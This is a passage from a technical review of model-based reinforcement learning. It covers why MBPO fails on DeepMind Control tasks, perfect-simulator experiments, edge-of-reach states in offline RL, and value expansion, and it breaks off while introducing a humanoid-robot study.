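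On the DMC tasks, MBPO sometimes matched SAC, sometimes learned more slowly, and sometimes never improved its policy. The first paper reports six of these failures and the follow-up reports seven: a one-legged hopper standing and hopping, a four-legged robot walking and running, and a humanoid standing, walking and running. SAC began improving immediately on the six tasks in the first paper. That paper's conclusion that synthetic data slowed learning on all 15 DMC tasks overstates its results, since MBPO matched SAC on some of them.

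The comparison should isolate the effect of the synthetic data, but the paper is unclear about how often SAC updates. Its discussion says that SAC makes one update per real step and MBPO makes 20, which would leave two differences between the agents. But its table of settings gives 20 for both. If the table is right, heavy updating alone can't explain the gap, because SAC updated just as often and still learned.

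A second agent, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), failed on the same six tasks. ALM predicts a learned representation of the state instead of the state itself. It builds on DDPG, a model-free algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and explores by adding random noise to its actions. With synthetic rollouts, ALM never improved on a random policy, but a version that trained its policy only on real transitions did well.

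ALM uses its rollouts to train the policy, not the critic, so bad synthetic data in the critic's targets can't explain its failure. Its policy learns directly from predicted rewards and values, so it could easily exploit the model. Whether it did is unknown, because the detailed tests that follow all concern MBPO.

A Dyna-style agent can do well on DMC. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories, had state-of-the-art sample efficiency there.

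The gap went unnoticed for years, partly because MBPO is slow to run. The six failed tasks alone would have taken the original code an estimated 100-plus days on one graphics processor, while the study's faster version took about four. Only two earlier studies had tried MBPO on DMC, and one of them noticed that MBPO couldn't reliably learn to hop.

### What differs between Gym and DMC

An episode on Gym usually ends when the robot falls. On DMC it continues, so a fallen robot can fill the replay buffer with data from lying on the ground. This difference was an obvious possible reason for MBPO's different results on the two benchmarks. In *Can We Hop in General?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) removed only the termination rule from Gym's Hopper, and MBPO then failed.

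But ALM still learned in that experiment, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note, and it failed on DMC's hopper, which also has no termination rule. MBPO did fairly well on DMC's two-legged walker without a termination rule. So termination matters on some tasks, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

The benchmarks also differ in their physics. DMC's humanoid has looser arms and legs, and Gym simulates motion with smaller time steps and a more accurate method. ALM learned to control the walker on Gym but failed on DMC, even though the walker has the same damping on both. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that no single difference explained the results.

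They also listed a difference in rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 on DMC and have no fixed scale on Gym. This difference later turned out to be central.

### Testing the model

If the model's errors cause MBPO to fail, they should be larger on the tasks where it fails. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's percentage error on transitions in the replay buffer.

| Tasks | Model error late in training | MBPO's performance |
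|---|---|---|
| Six Gym tasks | Well below 25% | Matched or beat SAC |
| Failed DMC tasks with the hopper | Above 100% | No better than random |
| Other failed DMC tasks | Above 25% | No better than random |

Error separates the successes from the failures, but its size doesn't predict how badly the agent fails. The humanoid and the four-legged robot did as badly as the hopper, even though their errors were much smaller. Percentage error is also an awkward measure, because it becomes very large when the true value is close to zero and it covers only stored actions, not the new ones in the model's rollouts.

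Another test varied the share of synthetic data in each training batch, from none up to MBPO's usual 95%. On two tasks, hopper standing and humanoid standing, larger shares led to lower final returns. The effect was stronger on the humanoid, where even the smallest nonzero share severely reduced the return. This is good evidence that the synthetic data caused the failure, though the test covered only two tasks, with three runs per setting on the humanoid.

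Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then searched for better settings in 441 runs. They tried 93 combinations on the standing hopper, with three runs of 50,000 steps each, and another 81 on both standing tasks, with one run of 200,000 steps per task. The combinations varied the width of the model's layers, its learning rate, how often it was retrained and how much synthetic data it produced.

Some of these changes made the model more accurate, but none helped the policy for long. In one run the hopper's return briefly reached 93 before falling back nearly to that of a random policy. SAC averaged 300 after the same number of steps. All the combinations kept the same training targets for the model, so the search could not have found the faults that the follow-up identified.

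### Replacing the model with the simulator

A more direct test is to remove model error. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed the DMC simulator so that it could start from any state in the replay buffer, then used it in place of the learned model. This made every synthetic transition correct. They kept MBPO's other settings, including the 95% share of synthetic data, and ran this version on six DMC tasks, some that MBPO had failed completely and some that it had learned.

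When the simulator replaced the learned model, MBPO improved its policy on tasks where it had previously learned nothing. Only the source of the transitions had changed, so errors in the learned model must have caused the complete failures on those tasks.

The perfect model still didn't give MBPO the advantage it has on Gym. On four of the six tasks, MBPO didn't consistently learn faster than SAC, and on the hopper it did worse. This is surprising because the simulator supplied 19 correct outcomes of the current policy's own actions for every real transition. If the critic's only problem were a lack of data on untried actions, so much correct data should have made a clear difference.

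However, not all four tasks show that synthetic data does harm. If an agent learns about as fast as SAC, the computation spent on synthetic data is wasted, but the agent's performance hasn't collapsed. The paper tends to treat both outcomes as failures of the Dyna approach, but they probably need different explanations.

### Testing the critic

On DMC, every true value lies between 0 and 100, not counting a bonus that SAC adds for randomness. On most of the failed tasks, MBPO's critic estimated values close to zero or far below it. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report estimates of around minus 100 million. The exception was the four-legged robot, where synthetic data made overestimation worse.

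The extreme underestimates mostly disappeared when the true simulator replaced the learned model, which again suggests that the model caused them. In their first paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suggested that real and synthetic transitions gave the critic conflicting targets.

They then tried the remedies that had worked for model-free agents. Layer normalisation, which had stopped those agents' critics from diverging, removed the most extreme value estimates in MBPO. But the estimates then often settled near zero, and the agent still couldn't consistently match SAC.

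Qiao and colleagues had found on Gym that partial resets helped when the model trained more often than usual. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reset all of the model's parameters every 20,000 steps, and also tried longer intervals, but the learning curves did not change. They found no significant overfitting in the model on either benchmark.

Resetting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps had more effect. On both tasks with the four-legged robot, MBPO went from learning nothing to beating ordinary SAC by a large margin. On the walking humanoid it improved but stayed behind SAC, and on the other tasks it had failed, it still learned nothing. When both methods used resets, SAC did better than MBPO on most tasks.

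The pattern fits the critic's errors. Resetting the critic can clear values that have grown too high, which was the problem with the four-legged robot. But if the model keeps predicting rewards that are too low, the new critic will soon learn the same low values.

### Rewards that the model barely learned

The first paper's evidence pointed to the model, but making it more accurate by ordinary means hadn't helped. In the follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil examined how the model learned when the agent's failure couldn't affect the model's training data. They trained SAC on the standing humanoid, kept the replay buffer from the most successful run, and gradually fed its transitions to MBPO's model, as if MBPO were collecting them. They did the same for Walker2d, a Gym task on which MBPO succeeds.

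On the humanoid, the model predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were clearly positive, because the rewards and states differed in scale. MBPO trains one network to predict both the state and the reward, and it normalises the network's inputs but not its targets. If the reward varies much less than the state, it has little influence on the loss.

Suppose one joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 10 and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that predicts the average of each has mean squared errors of 100 and 0.01. Reducing the velocity error by 1% lowers the loss by 1, a hundred times as much as predicting the reward perfectly would. The predicted variance in MBPO's loss could in principle correct this imbalance, but the network first has to learn that the reward's variance is small.

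The critic then learns from these low rewards. If the humanoid stands well, it earns about 1 per step and the true value is about 100. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0 for every synthetic transition, and the critic sees the same states and actions in the real and synthetic data. With 95% synthetic data, the average reward is 0.05 and the critic learns a value of about 5. The difference in learned value between a good policy and a poor one shrinks by the same factor of 20.

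This arithmetic explains values near zero but not values of minus 100 million. A predicted reward of −1 at every step would only lower the value to −100, and reaching minus 100 million would take a reward of minus one million per step. The extreme values must therefore come from either wildly wrong predictions or the kind of runaway bootstrapping that occurs in model-free critics.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested their diagnosis by normalising each target separately, using the average and spread of the data in the buffer. The error in predicted rewards fell almost to zero. When they ran MBPO online with this change, the critic's values rose as the agent explored. For the first time, the policy learned to do better than random on the standing humanoid, though it still did much worse than SAC.

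### Predicting changes or predicting states

The second fault Barkley and Fridovich-Keil identified is that MBPO predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. Many learned models do this because most quantities change little from one step to the next, so the network doesn't have to relearn the whole state. But on the humanoid, the model's predicted variance was much higher than on Walker2d, even after normalisation. The variance fell sharply when the model predicted the next state directly.

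The variance is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 1 across the data but changes by about 0.05 per step. An error of 0.01 in the next angle is 1% of the standard deviation for a model that predicts the angle, but 20% of the typical change for a model that predicts the change. If the variances are in normalised units, the second model's variance is 400 times as high, although both predictions are equally accurate. The comparison also used a single run.

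The agent's returns are better evidence. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained agents with all four combinations of the two changes on all seven failed tasks, three times each.

| The model predicts | Targets not normalised | Targets normalised |
|---|---|---|
| The change in the state | Close to random | Modest improvement, low returns |
| The next state | Close to random | Strong returns on five of seven tasks |

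Direct prediction alone achieved almost nothing, which makes sense if the reward is the first obstacle. More accurate next states can't help much when nearly all the predicted rewards are zero. Direct prediction may even worsen the imbalance, because the state usually varies more than its one-step change, which leaves the reward with even less influence on an unnormalised loss.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the version with both changes Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL). Over six runs per task, it beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both tasks with the four-legged robot. It still matched MBPO's strong results on all six Gym tasks.

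They had diagnosed the faults mainly on one task, the standing humanoid, so the success on four others is good evidence that the same faults were present there. It's less clear that the faults worked in the same way, because the four-legged robot's critic had been overestimating values, which rewards close to zero don't explain.

Widening the model's layers from 200 to 400 units further improved the humanoid results. The same change had not helped on the standing humanoid in the earlier search, so the extra capacity was useful only once the targets were right.

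The baseline is ordinary SAC, which is no longer a strong one on DMC. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, resets alone had more than doubled SAC's performance there. FTFL's results show that synthetic data can help SAC, but not that it helps more than other uses of the same computation.

### Filtering out uncertain predictions

If synthetic data causes trouble because some of it is unreliable, an agent could use the model's uncertainty to reject the worst predictions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two successors of MBPO that do this, adapting both to one-step rollouts and running them on the DMC tasks where MBPO collapses.

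M2AC measures how much one network in the ensemble disagrees with the rest. It keeps the half of the synthetic transitions with the least disagreement and subtracts a small penalty from their predicted rewards. MACURA, introduced in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, accepts a transition only if the disagreement is below a threshold that adjusts during training. It can reject every transition in a round, whereas M2AC always keeps half.

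Neither method learned on these tasks with the original model, but both recovered when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave them FTFL's model. The researchers conclude that the main problem is how the model learns, not which of its predictions the agent uses.

This makes sense for M2AC, because its penalty lowers rewards that are already too low. The networks in its ensemble also train on the same badly scaled targets, so they can all underestimate the rewards.

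The result for MACURA is less informative because the threshold was loose. The method takes the 95th percentile of disagreement in each round, averages it over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor, here 5. In a typical round, MACURA would reject a transition only if its disagreement was more than five times the 95th percentile, so the filter probably let nearly everything through. The factor came from MACURA's published setting for Gym's humanoid, where rollouts last many steps and uncertainty can grow with each one. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil say they didn't tune either method exhaustively. A much stricter threshold might have prevented the collapse, but only by rejecting so much synthetic data that MBPO became close to SAC.

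### The two tasks the repair did not fix

FTFL still failed on both hopper tasks. With the two faults fixed, the model predicted rewards properly and had lower variance, but the agent's progress stalled.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected the hopper's contact sensor, which measures the force on its foot and so jumps in value when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks describe each number in the next state with a single bell curve, which suits smooth quantities better than sudden jumps. Suppose that, given the network's inputs, the sensor is equally likely to read 0 or 4. The best-fitting curve has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the most common synthetic readings are around 2, which the real sensor never reads.

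With the sensor removed from the observations, FTFL matched SAC at standing but not at hopping, so the sensor explains at most one of the two remaining failures. Removing contact readings is also not a general remedy, because another robot might need them.

### A collapse without exploitation

On the humanoid tasks, the model predicted almost no reward for any action, so MBPO's policy probably scored badly in the model as well as in reality. The policy had no useful differences between actions to learn from, and it hadn't found an action whose results the model overrated.

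Such a model is still almost certain to rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, by the formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, but that isn't what stopped the agent from learning. The usual protections against exploitation, such as uncertainty penalties, are designed to prevent the opposite error.

The four-legged robot may be different. Its critic overestimated values, as we would expect from model exploitation, but ordinary errors in valuing untried actions would have the same effect. Distinguishing the two causes would require comparing the policy's return in the model with its return in the environment.

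Underestimation also lasts longer than overestimation, because the agent avoids the actions it underrates. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that only deliberate exploration can correct those values.

As a result, the agent's real experience becomes narrow. A humanoid that never learns to stand fills its buffer with falls, and nearly all of them earn little reward. The rewards in the buffer then vary even less, so they have even less weight in the model's loss. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe a similar loop, in which low values upset SAC's balance between exploration and exploitation and make the data less varied.

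In their controlled test, the model learned from a successful SAC agent's data and still predicted rewards near zero. The failure can therefore start without narrow data, although narrow data can keep it going.

### Why MAD-TD succeeded where MBPO failed

MAD-TD also trains its critic on one-step synthetic data, and Voelcker and colleagues found that this improved its performance on DMC's dog and humanoid tasks. The humanoid is one of the robots on which MBPO collapsed, but the two agents differ in many ways.

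| | MBPO | MAD-TD |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic share of each batch | 95% | 5% |
| Updates per real step | 20 | 8 |
| Synthetic examples per real step | 4,864 | About 205 |
| Model-free algorithm | SAC | TD3 |
| The model predicts | Changes in the robot's measured state | A learned representation of the state |
| Critic | No normalisation | Normalised features |
| Choice of actions | Policy alone | Policy and one step of planning |

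The most striking difference between MAD-TD and MBPO is that MAD-TD uses a smaller share of synthetic data, but this can't be the whole reason for its success. In the test on the standing humanoid, even a minimal share of synthetic data, with its bad predictions, did MBPO serious harm.

FTFL keeps MBPO's 95% share of synthetic data, its 20 updates per step, SAC and the measured state, yet it beats SAC on all three humanoid tasks. None of those choices alone makes an agent fail when the model learns from suitable targets. The most likely explanation for the contrast is therefore that MAD-TD's model made better predictions, perhaps because its learned representation avoids the differences in scale between raw measurements. This is an inference from comparing agents that also differ in several other ways. ALM also predicted a learned representation and failed, so predicting one does not guarantee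 success.

The share of synthetic data may still matter once the model works. MAD-TD did worse when that share was large, and FTFL's results don't rule out that it would do better with a smaller one.

### How far the repair settles the dispute

The repair fixes the model, so it can't explain why MBPO with a perfect model still fell short of SAC. The two results would conflict if they concerned the same tasks, because MBPO would then have beaten SAC with an imperfect model but not with a perfect one. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil single out the hopper from the simulator test, and the repair also failed there. Both results on that robot show that better predictions help but aren't enough.

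Errors in predicting the contact sensor can't fully explain MBPO's poor results on the hopper. MBPO still did worse than SAC there when it used the true simulator, which gets every sensor reading right, so something other than prediction error must be holding the agent back. Finding out whether accuracy is all that matters for the humanoid and the four-legged robot would require comparing the simulator directly with the repaired model on the same tasks.

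On those five tasks, though, it is now fairly clear that the complete collapse came largely from a fault in how one widely copied agent trained its model, rather than from a limit of Dyna-style learning on DMC. Rollouts lasted one step, so compounding errors weren't responsible, and the agent recovered without any change to its critic, its exploration or the amount of synthetic data.

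## Does a perfect model remove the failure?

Replacing only an agent's learned model with the true simulator makes every synthetic transition correct, so there are no model errors to compound or for the policy to exploit. If the agent still fails, the cause must be the critic, the data or the way the agent uses its rollouts. In this test, MBPO stopped collapsing on DMC but still didn't consistently beat SAC. Other researchers have run the same kind of test on other agents.

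It is hard to replace the learned model with a perfect one without changing anything else. The swap also removes the randomness that comes from picking a different network at each step, and it removes any uncertainty penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise.

### Perfect predictions on fixed datasets

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on the D4RL datasets, which the agent learns from without collecting new experience. The test starts from MOBILE, a 2023 successor to MOPO and one of the strongest methods with an uncertainty penalty. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The "mixed" data come from the replay buffer of an agent that was still learning.

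| Robot and dataset | Learned model with penalty | True simulator, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

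The agent lost more than 90% of its score on every Walker2d dataset and roughly 90% or more on two of the three Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah suffered much less. The right-hand column applies equally to MOPO and MOReL, since without their penalties all these methods are essentially MBPO on a fixed dataset.

Between the table's columns, the predictions become exact and the penalty disappears, so the table alone doesn't show that accuracy hurts performance. Sims and colleagues also ran the agent on Walker2d's medium-expert data with a learned model and no penalty. It performed poorly there too, and its Q-values grew exponentially. So the perfect model didn't cause the failure. The penalty had been preventing it, and exact predictions weren't enough to prevent it without the penalty.

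### States that the critic never updates

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the point where each rollout stops. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. In a stochastic environment, almost any state has some tiny chance of being reached early, so they require only that this chance be below a small threshold under every policy.

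Suppose rollouts last five steps and state D is edge-of-reach. A rollout that ends in D adds a transition from the previous state, C, to D. The critic updates its value for C towards the reward plus 0.99 times its value for D. But it never updates its value for D, because no transition in the data starts there, so D keeps whatever value the network gives it. If that value is 100 too high, the updates pass an error of 99 to C and, step by step, an error of about 95 to the state where the rollout began.

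Sims and colleagues prove that errors pass back along the rollout in this way. That alone would leave the error bounded, but two other effects make it explode. The policy learns to prefer actions that lead towards D, which brings more rollouts there. And because the critic is a single network, raising its value for C tends to raise its value for D as well, which raises the next target for C. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already shown, in their two-state example, that the same loop can occur with a perfect model. If each round of updates made the error just 1% larger, an error of 100 would pass 10 billion after about 1,850 rounds.

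This is the same problem of untried actions, but it occurs in the last state of a rollout. The agent can use a model to try any action in the states it reaches earlier, but it never tries one in the last state, however much synthetic data it generates.

With one-step rollouts, nearly every state the model predicts is edge-of-reach unless it also appears in the dataset. Most of these states do no harm, because they lie close to states the critic has trained on and it generalises to them well enough. States far from any training data are dangerous.

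### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a small environment where they could compute the true values. The agent moves around a plane, and its next position is its current position plus its action. Rollouts start inside a central square and use the true dynamics. An episode lasts 30 steps, but the rollouts stop after 10, so the agent can never act from positions that take exactly 10 steps to reach.

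The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to drift towards states it had rarely sampled, where the critic's errors were largest. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and from then on no data could correct the critic. The Q-values grew without limit, and the final policy moved towards an arbitrary point on the edge regardless of the reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the critic's estimates with the true values at edge-of-reach states only. The agent learned a good policy, although the correction applied to just 0.4% of the states used in training. (The share is probably so small partly because the correction works. Once the edge no longer looks attractive, the policy has no reason to go there.)

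This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a task designed to show it. The evidence is less direct for the D4RL robots, because nobody can list which of a robot's states are edge-of-reach. Sims and colleagues instead tested the main rival explanation, that the policy exploits a learned model that greatly overestimates rewards.

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the learned model | True average reward |
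|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A reward of 4 at every step gives a value of about 400 when the discount factor is 0.99. The Q-values rose above 10 billion, which would require a reward of about 100 million at every step, so inflated rewards can't explain the explosion. A model could still predict rewards correctly but also predict impossible next states, whose values the critic overestimates, as in Aminmansour and colleagues' experiments. But the agent also collapsed with the true simulator, which never predicts an impossible state, so the failure can occur without such errors.

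### Pessimism about values instead of predictions

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), leaves the model alone and changes the critic. The agent trains $N$ critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s',\pi(s')) \qquad \text{for } n = 1,\dots,N$$

Where the critics have had plenty of training, they roughly agree, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, nothing in training makes them agree. If their errors there are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. This reverses the optimiser's curse, because the policy still picks the action with the highest estimated value, but the least certain estimates have been lowered the most. RAVL also includes a term that discourages the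 critics from becoming too similar, since ten identical critics would show no disagreement at these states. In the small environment, the critics disagreed much more about edge-of-reach states than about others.

With the true simulator, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets in the first table, including 101 on Walker2d's medium data, where the agent without a penalty had scored 7. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 across 12 datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE, so an agent that doesn't penalise model uncertainty can nearly match one of the best agents that does. RAVL does need some adjustment when the model changes, and Sims and colleagues retuned its diversity term for the simulator runs, raising it from 1 to 200 on one dataset.

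The learned model still gives RAVL an advantage over EDAC, a model-free method with the same kind of critics. EDAC's critics give different values for any action unlike those in the dataset, so using the lowest value keeps the policy close to past behaviour. The model lets RAVL train its critics on the current policy's own actions, and their values differ mostly for states that rollouts reach only at their final step. On HalfCheetah, RAVL scored 78.7 on the medium data and 74.9 on the mixed data, while EDAC scored 65.9 and 61.3.

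### Do uncertainty penalties work by accident?

If edge-of-reach states cause the failure, it is odd that penalties on model uncertainty prevent it. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties work by accident. A model is usually least certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so a penalty meant to protect the agent from bad predictions also discourages it from visiting states on which the critic has never been trained.

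The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics, which measures their overlap, was 0.49 on Hopper's mixed data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. These correlations are positive but weak, and even the highest means that one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The collapse without a penalty and RAVL's success support the claim better than the correlations do.

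MOReL fits the argument better. Its HALT state ends the rollout with a fixed low value, so the agent never bootstraps from an uncertain state. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, this is why MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding errors, while MOPO, which does bootstrap from uncertain states, is limited to one to five steps.

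Sims and colleagues describe model errors as a separate problem from edge-of-reach states. They say edge-of-reach states are the main problem on D4RL because models of its robots are already very accurate. On tasks where the agent learns from camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

### Longer rollouts as a cure

NEUBAY, the agent introduced in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, uses learned models without a penalty and relies on long rollouts to discount the critic's error at the end of each one. Sims and colleagues analyzed how errors pass back, and the paper extends their result to a policy that remembers the whole episode. With a discount of 0.99, 97% of the error at the end remains after a 3-step rollout and 90% after a 10-step one, but only 8% remains after 256 steps. The next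 table gives NEUBAY's scores with fixed-length rollouts and with its usual rule, which continues each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its maximum on the dataset.

| Robot and dataset | 3 steps | 10 steps | 256 steps | Until uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41.9 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 4.0 | 54.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 3.8 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 110.6 |
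| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.7 | 3.2 | 115.8 | 114.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 2.4 | 4.5 | 60.2 | 106.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 2.2 | 4.5 | 118.4 | 120.7 |

Short rollouts without a penalty also failed on Hopper and Walker2d with the learned models used here, so Sims and colleagues' result isn't peculiar to the simulator. HalfCheetah was again the most robust of the three, though not immune. Discounting alone can't explain how much it recovered as rollouts lengthened from 3 to 10 steps, since the surviving share of the critic's error falls only from 97% to 90%. Longer rollouts probably also help by training the critic on more of the states that would otherwise lie at the edge.

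The results are also evidence against stopping rollouts at the first sign of uncertainty. With a stricter threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the uncertainty in the dataset, most rollouts lasted between 1 and 10 steps, and NEUBAY's score fell to 5 or below on 16 of 28 datasets.

But some of NEUBAY's results don't fit the view that penalties only make up for short rollouts. With long rollouts on Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with a modest one. The same penalty lowered the score on Walker2d's medium data from 106.4 to 77.9 and hardly changed the average across the 12 D4RL robot datasets. Long rollouts had already dealt with most of the critic's error at the end of each rollout, so on Hopper the penalty probably helped in another way, perhaps by protecting the agent from model errors.

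### Perfect models in value expansion

A model can also improve the critic's targets without adding any synthetic transitions to its training data. In value expansion, the agent takes a real transition, simulates $H$ further steps from the next state, and bootstraps only at the end:

$$r + \gamma\left[\hat r_1 + \gamma\hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_H + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_H, a_H)\right]$$

The formula leaves out SAC's bonus for randomness. With $H = 0$, it is the ordinary target. The critic still trains only on real states and actions, so this isn't Dyna-style learning, but a longer rollout should again reduce the effect of the critic's error.

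In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) compared learned models with the true simulator at horizons from 0 to 30 steps. They used five continuous control tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with nine runs per setting. With the true simulator, the best final return was about 20% higher than plain SAC's, and horizons beyond five steps added almost nothing. The learned model gave no significant gain in final return. They also tested the true simulator, but no learned model, on four simplified Atari games, where value expansion didn't help at any horizon.

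Retrace, a model-free alternative, did about as well as value expansion with the learned model. It uses the rewards recorded in the replay buffer and gives less weight to actions that the current policy is unlikely to take. At a horizon of five steps, it ran up to 15 times faster than value expansion with a model.

Palenicek and colleagues looked for the reason. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier, but removing the noise didn't help, whether they used a deterministic policy or averaged each critic target over 30 simulated rollouts. Changing the discount on one task made no difference either. The most informative result may be that the average target was nearly the same at every horizon, so the critic's estimates were already about right. Removing most of the critic's error has little effect if the error is small. On fixed datasets the error can run into the billions, and there NEUBAY's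 long rollouts raised scores from complete failure to expert level.

They found a different problem when the agent trained its policy by differentiating through the simulated steps. A small change to an early action affects every later state, so the gradients can grow enormously. On HalfCheetah, they exploded from 3 steps onwards with the true simulator, but only from 20 steps with the learned model. The neural network probably smooths over the sudden forces when a foot hits the ground, so accuracy can be a disadvantage when a model is used this way.

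*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, ran the test on the same five tasks, with five runs each. Longer rollouts helped with the true simulator, but with a learned model they badly hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The paper concluded that more accurate models would make value expansion more efficient. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023), the learned model did almost as well as the simulator, and the group concluded instead that "the bottleneck lies elsewhere". The test can only measure how much a perfect model would improve on a particular learned one, and that gap seems to have been smaller for the later models.

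### Why unlimited correct data may not help

Researchers who gave Dyna-style agents a perfect dynamics model found collapse on D4RL and no consistent advantage over SAC on DMC. These results contradict Palenicek and colleagues, who deliberately left Dyna-style agents out of their own experiments and considered it "trivial to realize" that such agents "can arbitrarily benefit from a perfect dynamics model". Their expectation is natural, because a synthetic transition from a perfect model is as good as a real one and the agent can generate an unlimited number of them.

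The assumption holds if the agent can simulate whole episodes, since this is equivalent to practising in the real environment without further real interaction. MBPO and its successors instead start from stored states and simulate only a few steps. With a perfect model, each simulated transition is correct, but the agent still can't freely choose where its transitions come from.

Holland and colleagues isolated this effect in their 2018 Atari tests with a perfect model. In one comparison, a Dyna-style agent with single-step rollouts and a model-free agent each trained on 10 million frames from the true game and made the same number of updates. The agents differed only in which states their additional transitions started from, yet in most of the six games the Dyna-style agent scored far below the model-free one. The results were similar with a linear critic in place of the neural network. Longer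 rollouts closed much of the gap, so the problem was a lack of variety in the Dyna-style agent's training data rather than model error.

A lack of variety explains why a perfect model might bring little benefit, but a collapse like the one on Walker2d also requires the critic's values to grow uncontrollably. The difference between the D4RL and DMC results probably comes from where rollouts can start. On D4RL the starting states never change, so a state at the edge stays there throughout training. On DMC the agent keeps acting in the real environment. If it heads for an overrated state and reaches it, that state enters the replay buffer, and later rollouts can start there.

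Edge-of-reach states might still account for part of MBPO's remaining shortfall on DMC, where Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used one-step rollouts. The simulator test doesn't settle this, but running the true simulator for 10 or 50 steps at a time would help, because a perfect model's predictions don't get worse over longer rollouts. If MBPO then outperformed SAC, short rollouts would have been the obstacle.

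### Where model errors may still dominate

An agent that still fails with a perfect model has some fault besides its learned model. The learned model may also have been harmful, because an agent can have two faults that are each serious enough to stop it learning. On the standing humanoid task, the learned model clearly did stop the agent, since MBPO began to learn only after Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected the model's training targets.

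The evidence from perfect models also comes mostly from tasks that are easy to model. D4RL's robot tasks have compact states, large datasets and motion that is smooth for most of each stride. An uncertainty penalty still helped in Sims and colleagues' image-based experiments, which suggests that model errors matter more when prediction is harder.

In AntMaze, another hard case, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. NEUBAY averaged 28.8 on six of these datasets, while the best model-based method in the comparison averaged 64.9. Many of its attempts ended near the start or against a nearby wall. Adding a penalty made its results much worse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* attributes the failures mainly to the agent exploring too little to find the reward and to its model poorly predicting a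 long series of contacts between the robot and its surroundings. Running NEUBAY with the true simulator would separate these causes, because if the agent still never reached the goal, prediction errors could not be the reason.

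## Does new real data repair an exploited model?

An agent that can still act in the real environment can respond to model exploitation by running the exploiting policy there, adding the failures to its data and retraining the model. If the main problem is narrow data, this should work well, because the policy collects the experience the model lacks. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for mixed sampling rests on the same idea. But the retrained model will still have errors, and the exploitability theorems imply that almost any imperfect model remains exploitable, so the next policy may exploit a different error.

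Real data can reduce exploitation while also moving it to a different action, as the earlier example of equally good actions shows. Suppose the agent repeatedly picks the best-looking of ten actions, tries it for real and corrects its estimate of that action's value. The first action it picks is overrated by 1.54 on average, the second by 1.00 and the third by 0.66. With 1,000 actions, ten corrections reduce the overrating only from 3.24 to about 2.3. In a neural network, each correction also changes the predictions for other actions, which may remove many related errors at once or create new ones.

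### Seven rounds on a humanoid robot

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, repaired an exploited model with data from a real robot. Their Unitree G1, a humanoid with a dexterous hand, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it above a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the robot and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model to predict the camera images. A reward network scored each predicted image by whether it looked like the frames a person had labelled as part of the task. The policy then learned from scratch inside the model, without imitating demonstrations.

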